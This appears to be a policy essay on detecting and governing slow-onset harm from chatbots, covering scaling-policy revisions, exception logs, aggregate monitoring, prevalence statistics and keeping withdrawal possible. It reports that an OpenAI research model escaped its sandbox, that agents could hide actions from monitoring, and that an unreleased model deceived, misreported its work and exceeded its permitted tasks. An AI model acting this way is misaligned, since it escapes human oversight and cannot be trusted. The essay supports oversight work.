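Anthropic made the largest revision in the study in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its scaling policy replaced version 2.2. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's account missed 58 of the 86 changes under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. The omitted changes included the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up comparisons of its versions. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

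Outsiders could object to the rewrite, unlike the O-ring decisions, because Anthropic announced it and explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did. But the company's argument for judging its own risk alongside competitors' is about competition, which points towards drift on the test proposed by Barkett and colleagues. A single revision cannot show whether the limits are drifting, and the July version also added a commitment to delay under certain conditions.

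OpenAI decided to stop work several times in the same year. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed testing environment. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

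That pause lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found new ways to escape and reach the internet, and the company repaired the flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

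OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after planning to release it in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This was not the model in the September incident. In internal tests, Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

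Despite intense competition, OpenAI stopped its most important work and withheld a product it had planned to launch within weeks. This suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always decide what a company does. But an escape from a sandbox is a clear signal, like the cracked fuel duct that led NASA to stop shuttle flights. NASA made its mistakes with small, ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive, and most slow-onset harm looks more like those. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a score for emotional reliance worsened slightly in release after release.

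### Making exceptions without losing the limit

Some exceptions are justified, such as when a release fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using or when a test turns out to be faulty. If a company forbids all exceptions, teams will probably find ways around the tests, so the aim is to allow justified exceptions without letting one become the reason for the next.

Companies have to write down their limits before anyone sees the results. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible, but they found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. No result can breach a limit worded that way. A better limit gives a number, the test that produces it and what must happen if a model fails. If the company later discovers that the number is wrong, it should change the limit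 openly for all later releases, at a time when no release is waiting for approval.

The written rule should also require evidence of safety before a release moves to the next stage. Barkett and colleagues warn that staged deployment repeats NASA's mistake if a release moves forward by default and someone has to prove harm to stop it. Engineers at NASA who wanted pictures of Columbia's damaged wing had to show there was a danger before they could get the pictures that might have shown it.

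**A log of every exception** lets a reviewer see a trend that no single request reveals. An entry could be as short as this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | At most 1% of replies in the emotional reliance test may break policy |
| Result | 1.2% of 4,000 replies (95% interval 0.9% to 1.6%) |
| Reason | The release closes a security flaw that attackers are using |
| Approved by | One named person outside the launch team |
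| Expires | After 30 days, when a version that meets the limit must be ready |
| Earlier exceptions to this limit | Two in the past year, at 1.1% and 1.2% |

The last row matters most because NASA's engineers assessed O-ring and foam damage one incident at a time. A log fails if staff can choose what goes in it. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only when managers had classed them as anomalies, which hid how common they were. A log also fails if staff can't use it. By 2003, only expert users could search the database's section on waivers, the agency's formal exceptions to its safety requirements.

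Changes to the limits themselves belong in the same log. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu notes that neither requires a list of every changed commitment, and proposes that developers publish one showing the direction of each change. A marked-up copy of the framework would be enough, though a reader could miss one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones.

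**An expiry date** on an exception makes the original limit apply again unless someone renews the exception. NASA's waivers did not lapse this way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36% of them, over 1,160, had gone ten years without review and had in practice become the standard.

Deadlines can be postponed, however. After a large piece of foam struck one of the space shuttle's boosters in October 2002, NASA managers set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next flight. They then postponed it until after the following flight, which was Columbia's last. A company can make postponement harder by allowing only one extension and requiring more senior approval for it. If no acceptable version exists by the deadline, the feature should go offline, which is realistic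 only if the company has prepared for that.

Reviewers outside the launch team need the power to refuse exceptions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority with the sole power to grant waivers, its own funding, and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA's earlier reform, after Challenger, had been weaker. It created a new safety office without direct authority, and the programmes being checked still funded the local safety teams. Later budget cuts reduced those teams' staff again.

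Formal independence is also of little use if reviewers get all their information from the launch team. Reviewers should be able to run their own tests and confirm that repairs work. METR and Redwood had not confirmed that OpenAI's fixes worked. One person should sign each exception. NASA collected signatures from everyone responsible for a launch, and the board concluded that this in effect made nobody accountable.

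The log is also a rough check on the reviewers. If careful reviewers would refuse about one request in ten, they would have only about a 1.5% chance of approving 40 in a row. But teams may be asking only when they have a good case, so someone senior should reread a sample of the requests before concluding that the review has become a formality.

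## Monitoring use in the aggregate after release

A company can enforce a limit on a release only if it measures what the limit covers. Slow-onset harm is more likely to show up after launch than before, and much of the evidence is in users' conversations. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so staff could read only a tiny fraction of their conversations, and many users would object to staff reading any. Aggregate usage analysis avoids both problems by using software to look for patterns across large numbers of conversations.

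### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio, one of the best-documented systems of this kind, uses language models instead of people to do the reading (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Software records simpler features, such as the number of turns.
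2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers called embeddings, in which similar meanings lie close together, and sorts them into groups.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes every group whose description still contains private information.
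6. Clio arranges what is left, often thousands of groups, into a hierarchy that staff can explore on a map.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude.

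Each step also loses something.

| Step | What disappears |
|---|---|
| Choosing conversations | Business customers, including every app that other companies build on Claude (in the published analysis) |
| Answering set questions | Whatever the questions leave out; a summary of the topic does not record how flattering the replies were |
| Grouping | The second subject of a conversation that had two |
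| Discarding small groups | Rare patterns |
| Describing each group | Unusual conversations that the sample missed |
| Checking for privacy | Whole groups, such as one about a problem in a single village or small firm |

Leaving out small groups matters most for rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum and a sample of one million, a pattern would have to occur in at least 1 conversation in 20,000 to be reported, even if Clio put every instance in the same group. A sample of ten million would lower the threshold to 1 in 200,000 and cost about $4,900 at the published rate, so the company can recover much of what it loses by analysing more conversations.

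### Guaranteeing privacy mathematically

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions, and a later model may follow them less well. Researchers have also begun to attack the method. *CLIOPATRA* examines how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, propose an alternative based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let x and x′ be two collections that differ by a single conversation, and let M be the method of analysis. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

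Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, apart from that allowance.

Urania also groups conversations by their embeddings, but it adds random noise when it picks the centres of the groups and again when it counts their members. It skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations.

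The noise matters little for large groups. If the count uses an ε of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 conversations, which is 1.4% of a group of 1,000 but 70% of a group of 20. The keyword list is a bigger limitation for slow-onset harm, because a new kind of harm may have no keyword. One version of Urania lets a model suggest new keywords from private conversations, but keeps a suggestion only if enough conversations share it.

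The guarantee also covers each conversation separately. For someone with 50 conversations in the collection, the effective ε is up to 50 times as large, so a guarantee of 10.5% can become a factor of almost 150. Heavy users, who have the most exposure to any slow harm, therefore get the weakest privacy protection. A company could reasonably use a system like Clio internally to look for new problems and publish differentially private counts of the problems it already knows about.

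### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for something close to slow-onset harm. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them away from their own values. They call this disempowerment potential and distinguish three kinds:

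- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' claims that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by accepting its verdict that a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that Claude wrote word for word.

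A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential was the kind most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The severe rate for each of the other two kinds of potential was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, which Sharma and colleagues treat as raising the risk.

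The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely with the subject of the conversation. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for society and culture and for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A company that tracked only the overall rate could therefore see it fall because more programmers had signed up, while conversations about relationships stayed just as risky.

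The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting what they had done. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and for action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users wrote "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted. The researchers found no such signs for value judgments in the December sample.

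These rates are probably accurate only to within about an order of magnitude. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but an error of one level is enough to turn a moderate case into a severe one. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

### A rise that nobody can pin on a model

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to look for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

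Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before that increase, but the new models alone probably don't explain it, because they should have caused a sudden jump and the rates instead rose gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started using Claude or rating it. More of the rated conversations concerned high-risk subjects by the end of the year, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

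Better models could also produce the rise by making fewer mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month and 50 of them (5%) have disempowerment potential. If a new model writes better code and 300 users no longer submit complaints, the same 50 conversations make up 7.1% of the remaining 700. The rate has risen even though nobody is at greater risk. A company could rule out this explanation by classifying a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping the totals after it deletes the text.

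Perhaps the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on user feedback is that users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three kinds a thumbs up more often than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only where they had apparently made a judgment or taken an action that did not reflect their values, partly because the signs of this often included regret. As with the GPT-4o update, a company that measured quality by approval would have seen a problem as a success. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply, which weakens the comparison.

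Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts that made disempowering replies likely. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's training, but it also means the training signal did little to correct the problem.

### What OpenAI's prevalence figures mean

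OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users showed signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
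| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. OpenAI cautioned that these were initial estimates and could change materially as its methods improved. Outside researchers were still relying on the estimates in 2026.

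ChatGPT did not necessarily harm any of these people, since some would have been in crisis without it. The published figure is compatible with ChatGPT having either caused or prevented cases. If 0.065% of users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway, ChatGPT accounts for the other 0.005%, or 40,000 people, whereas if 0.075% would have, it prevented 40,000 cases.

Weekly prevalence also depends on both the number of new crises and how long they last. If a model triggers no extra crises but makes each one last twice as long, the weekly figure roughly doubles. Tracking how many people show signs for the first time each month, and how long those signs continue, would help distinguish the two.

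### When most of the flags are wrong

Prevalence figures depend on a classifier, and even a very good classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of other people it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier detects them with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Of one million users, 700 have these signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 999 people. In total, it flags about 1,629 people, or 0.16% of users, and only 39% of those flags are correct.

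If specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.85%, perhaps because users have started to write more fiction about madness, false flags rise to 1,499 and the total rises by 31% to 2,129. With the original specificity, real cases would have to rise by 79%, from 0.07% to about 0.126%, to produce the same total. A drop of 0.05 percentage points in specificity can therefore look like a mental health emergency. Similarly, a small improvement in specificity could hide a real increase.

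A company that knows both accuracy figures can calculate the true prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, or 0.07%. But measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 checked conversations from people who are not cases. Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers check 400 and find that 39% are correct, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The company can multiply that share by the number of flags each month to see whether it is catching more real cases. It still has to check separately whether the classifier has started to miss more real cases.

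Results from real detectors differ far more than this example suggests. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight risky chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging users to replace human relationships, and ran four versions on the same 10,066 replies. The share of replies with at least one flag ranged from 0.4% for a language model acting as judge to 3.8% for a small neural network. A two-stage version flagged 1.5%, which is odd because it was designed to flag only replies that the judge also flags. A company that switched detectors could report a ninefold change in flagged replies even if the chatbot stayed the same.

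The results also show how a change in users' habits can affect the measured rates. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. More than three-quarters of those replies contained stage directions of the kind people use in role-play. If role-play became more popular, this rate would rise even if the chatbot was no more likely to mislead anyone about what it is.

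Checking flags usually requires someone to read conversations, which aggregate analysis was supposed to avoid. Akpinar and colleagues recommend validating detectors on synthetic and public conversations, but caution that the measured accuracy may not hold in real use. A company could ask some users for permission to review their conversations, though people in crisis may be less likely to agree. Expert reviewers also disagree with one another. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

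### Telling drift from noise

A weekly figure will go up and down even if nothing has changed. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart helps detect lasting drift by adding up small excesses that would mean little on their own.

Suppose that a company runs the classifier above on a random million users each week and normally gets about 1,630 flags. Chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of about √1,630, or 40. If xₜ is the number of flags in week t, the running total is

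Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1,630 − 20)

Subtracting an extra 20 (half a standard deviation) makes the total fall back towards zero in ordinary weeks. The company investigates if the total passes 200 (five standard deviations).

| Week | Flags without drift | Running total | Flags with drift | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,690 | 40 | 1,665 | 15 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,690 | 55 |
| 3 | 1,650 | 0 | 1,650 | 55 |
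| 4 | 1,570 | 0 | 1,695 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 50 | 1,660 | 110 |
| 6 | 1,610 | 10 | 1,700 | 160 |
| 7 | 1,640 | 0 | 1,680 | 190 |
| 8 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,690 | 230 |

Both series peak at 1,700 flags, so a reviewer who looked only at each one's worst week would see no difference. The chart raises an alarm for the second series in week 8.

If the weekly number of flags rises permanently by 40, the chart takes about 10 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A rule that triggers only when a single week is more than three standard deviations above normal takes about 44 weeks. With either method, the company should expect a false alarm less than once a decade if chance is the only source of variation. A rise of 40 flags corresponds to an increase in true prevalence from 0.07% to about 0.074%, which would be more than 50,000 extra people among 1.2 billion users.

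The chart shows that something has changed but not what. To check whether the classifier caused the change, the company can run it every week on the same stored conversations, which should give the same result each time. When the company replaces the classifier, it should run the old and new versions side by side for several weeks. Holidays and exam seasons can also cause false alarms, so the normal level may need to vary with the time of year. But the company should not reset the normal level after each release, because the total would then start again from zero. With 20 such charts, the company should expect a false alarm about once a year even without these complications.

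### Evidence from outside the company

Outside sources can show things that a company's own data leave out, and they don't depend on the company's willingness to publish.

**Incident reports** are the most familiar source. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford AI Index figures showing that recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a rise is hard to interpret because the count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If reports double while use triples and reporting habits stay the same, the rate of harm per use has fallen by a third.

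Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for Americans who discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that use was growing while each conversation became safer.

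Adjusting for exposure is the right approach, but these numbers are weak. The estimate applies OpenAI's 0.15% to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot, so it could not have detected a change in how often users discuss suicide. It also takes the rate of bad responses from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so the true rate was probably far below 60%.

The incident databases could not fill the gap. In one of them, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two reports that each covered many cases, one of them about OpenAI's own estimate. Databases built from news stories also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and slow-onset harm is rarely any of these. Mandatory reporting will not help much either, since California's law and New York's upcoming one mainly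 cover catastrophic harm and security failures.

**Surveys** include people who don't use AI. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's effects using only company data to studying smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes. In a US survey of 1,163 adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. This difference matters because education also affects health. But if a problem affects 0.07% of the population, a survey of that size would include, on average, fewer than one person who has it. A survey would need about 143,000 people to find 100 of them.

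**Health data** have better measures of outcomes, but hospital records seldom include which chatbot a patient uses. Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would collect both kinds of information. It would measure the mental health of teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new cases of depression. They also suggest using sudden changes, such as a new safety filter or law, that alter many people's exposure at once for reasons unrelated to their health.

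**Social media** can provide much earlier warnings. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that appeared to describe harm from AI. It identified problems missing from an established expert list, including grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion. Posts about this grief spiked around particular events.

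Rowe and colleagues do not claim that these posts represent the public. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and nobody knows how many people had the same experience without posting about it. Only 70% of the selected posts that the researchers checked described harm. They also report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure comes from a check of 50 selected and 50 rejected posts. One of the 50 had been wrongly rejected, and the same error rate across the whole collection would mean that the model missed up to about 100,000 relevant posts and found nearer 80% of them. Reddit posts are therefore more useful for suggesting which harms to measure than for estimating how common those harms are.

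All these sources would be more useful if researchers could combine them with usage data, but developers hold that data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a competitive reason to keep it private even when publishing it would serve the public. Developers also choose the definitions, the classifier and the publication date, so outsiders can't tell whether a falling rate reflects a safer model or a stricter definition. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, which lets other companies apply the same definitions to their own chatbots. It would also help if companies published their monthly flags with the number of users, the classifier version and the share of flags that reviewers found correct. An independent auditor could run a fixed classifier on a company's servers and receive only the totals.

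Many companies that build products on these models have little to publish. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they had deployed.

### What transcripts cannot show

Even a perfect classifier run on every conversation would have access only to what people typed. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later has little reason to go back and mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their rates of actual disempowerment as minimums. The people a chatbot has misled most may also be the least likely to complain. Most of the users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

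Some harms cannot be seen in the text of conversations. A student who can no longer write an essay alone makes the same request as one who is just in a hurry. A person who stops seeing friends may never tell the chatbot, and one who feels worse may stop using it.

Sharma and colleagues also had to look at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not see whether someone's reliance on Claude grew from month to month. A company could follow its users over time if they agreed, but it would still miss what they do elsewhere. If someone uses one chatbot at work and another for companionship at night, neither developer sees the whole pattern.

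Transcripts also don't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, so claims about cause need trials with a comparison group. But companies could make transcripts more informative by asking a random sample of consenting users about their sleep, friendships and mood every few months, and checking which patterns in their conversations came before a decline. Akpinar and colleagues consider linking a chatbot's behaviour to independently measured outcomes the most important next step, because without it nobody knows which of their eight warning signs predict harm.

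## Keeping withdrawal possible and deciding when to use it

When a company learns that a release is doing harm, it can usually restore the previous version within hours or days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. This technical rollback is easier to preserve than practical reversibility, the ability of people and institutions to do without the newer version. A hospital may still own its old software and have the right to switch back, but that right is of little use if nobody on the night shift can work with the old software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a nominal right to withdraw from the practical ability to reverse a delegation.

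### What makes a release hard to undo

The evidence that AI use erodes established skills is still mixed, but an organisation can lose the ability to do a job even if nobody forgets anything. If it dismisses half its claims staff, it loses half its capacity to process claims manually on the day they leave. The remaining staff may then rebuild the process around the AI, with shorter deadlines and fewer handovers, so that the old way of working no longer fits the process.

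*AI Debris* (2026) argues that ability may not return once managers remove the system, though they often assume it will. It uses the term "capability debris" for the lost expertise and confidence that remain a problem after the AI has gone. It cites Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018), who studied a firm that stopped using its fixed-asset accounting software and then found that its accountants had lost much of the skill the work required.

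Other companies' products may also depend on a model, sometimes without their owners knowing. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) explains how website owners can check whether their plugins rely on GPT-4o or its smaller version. According to the article, OpenAI will remove both models in January 2027 from its API, the service other companies use to access its models.

### The dilemma of control

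In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. People can change a technology easily early on, but they know too little about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

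Collingridge recommended keeping the ability to change a technology even after it is in wide use, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this. Staged deployment only partly preserves this ability, because each stage gives the company more evidence but also gives users more time to become dependent. Six months of use by a million people is much more informative than two weeks of use by 5,000, but also much harder to reverse.

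The dilemma describes a tendency, since change that is "costly and slow" is still possible. AI companies can also see how people use their products and change those products overnight, which carmakers could not do. But a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within a few years, so dependence can develop quickly too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators' best chance to control a chatbot's behaviour comes before many users become attached to it. The paper studied the first public reactions to GPT-4o's removal, so it can show that attachment produces resistance, but not when regulators' best chance ends.

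### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users lost a source of comfort, and others lost a tool they worked with. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people in the second group who had learned the model's quirks, refined their prompts and built business processes around its output.

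OpenAI reversed the decision within days. By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as Willison recorded. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

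On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users had been unable to choose it since August, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. If 5% of users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

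Users protested again, and a petition drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a *Wired* report. The article also describes Huiqian Lai's analysis of nearly 1,500 posts from the first removal, in which 22% of the posts discussed GPT-4o as a companion. People upset enough to post are not typical users, so this percentage does not measure how common such attachment was among users overall.

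This time OpenAI kept to its decision to retire GPT-4o. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3, and old conversations moved to newer models. This preserved people's work, but not GPT-4o's conversational manner, which many of them missed.

GPT-4o's lasting removal came 190 days after the first, which shows that users' attachment can delay a withdrawal without preventing it. But this was a fairly easy case, because OpenAI had a replacement ready and could wait until most people had moved to it. The company did not give harm as a reason, although Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* reports that GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits, including wrongful-death claims. A company trying to stop a serious harm could not wait six months, because its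 users would remain exposed throughout. A sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who rely on the product, so the company needs a plan to support them.

The campaign was still active in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that one supporter had made a new proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, without its training data or methods. Users could then keep the model without OpenAI having to keep running it.

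Publishing the weights would also make withdrawal impossible, because OpenAI would have no control over the copies. A company should wait to publish weights until the slowest harm it has reason to suspect has had time to appear. A company that wants to preserve an old model for research could give the weights to an archive where approved researchers can run the model but not copy it.

### A model of the human fallback

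A company can make a series of sensible decisions and still lose its staff's ability to take over when its AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm whose AI does a job better than its staff but sometimes fails, leaving them to do the work alone. The firm has to decide how much of the work to give its staff while the AI is working. Giving them more lowers output now but preserves their skills for later.

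The model measures a worker's skill, s, and the AI's capability, α, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The AI fails with probability π, and h is the share of the work that goes through the worker. For a worker less capable than the AI, skill in the next period is

s′ = s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here γ is the rate at which skill fades when the AI does the work, and φ is the rate at which involved workers learn. Skill stays constant when the part in square brackets is zero, which happens at

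h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values from one of the paper's illustrations, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time keeps their skill if 57% of the work goes through them. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, that share rises to 92%. If this more reliable AI has a capability of 0.9 and the worker has a skill of 0.6, the worker's skill falls to about 0.51 in one period with no involvement, but rises only to about 0.61 with full involvement.

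A more reliable AI therefore makes skill harder to maintain. It also gives the firm less reason to try, because the firm expects to need the fallback less often. Competition can weaken the incentive further, because workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, and a firm can benefit from skills that a competitor paid to preserve. In one example, the firm that invested nothing in preserving skills earned 7.73 per worker, while the firm that did invest earned 7.47.

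The model explains well why a well-run firm might choose to let its fallback decline, but it is a poor basis for predicting how fast. It has only two periods, and its parameters are illustrative. It assumes that workers at least as good as the AI never lose skill, which rules out deskilling among the best experts. The 92% figure also depends on the assumption that people learn most when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails. In another version by Singh and colleagues, people learn by working alongside a functioning AI, and the required share is 37.5% for the same values of φ and γ, however reliable the AI is.

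A withdrawal is also worse than the failures in the model, because it affects every worker at once and does not end when the system comes back. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates longer interruptions to an automated checker that helps staff find errors. With the best checker, an organisation found 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed. With the weakest checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%, because staff had kept more of their skill. After ten periods of rebuilding, the gap between the two organisations during the interruption had shrunk to about 6 percentage points. These results are also simulated, but they suggest that the first weeks of a withdrawal may be the most dangerous.

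*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a different model and is more optimistic, estimating that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most human capability. It treats the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study as part of a universal pattern, but the evidence on deskilling is too mixed to support that. Preserving most of a skill takes less practice than preserving all of it, which may explain part of the difference between 20% and 92%. The estimates are still so far apart that a company should test its own staff before relying on either.

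### When the fallback runs out before the harm appears

Suppose an insurer introduces AI to settle claims. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On the first day, its staff could still settle every claim by hand, and half that capacity would be enough to handle the urgent ones. The capacity then falls by 5% a month as people leave or get out of practice. After n months, the share left is 0.95^n, which reaches one half at

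n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 months

The AI also underpays customers with unusual injuries, but this becomes clear only after 18 months, when enough of them have appealed.

| Month | Manual capacity left | Evidence of harm | Can the insurer withdraw the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None | Yes |
| 6 | 74% | None | Yes |
| 12 | 54% | None | Yes, barely |
| 13.5 | 50% | None | Only just |
| 18 | 40% | Clear | No; staff could handle only about four-fifths of urgent claims |

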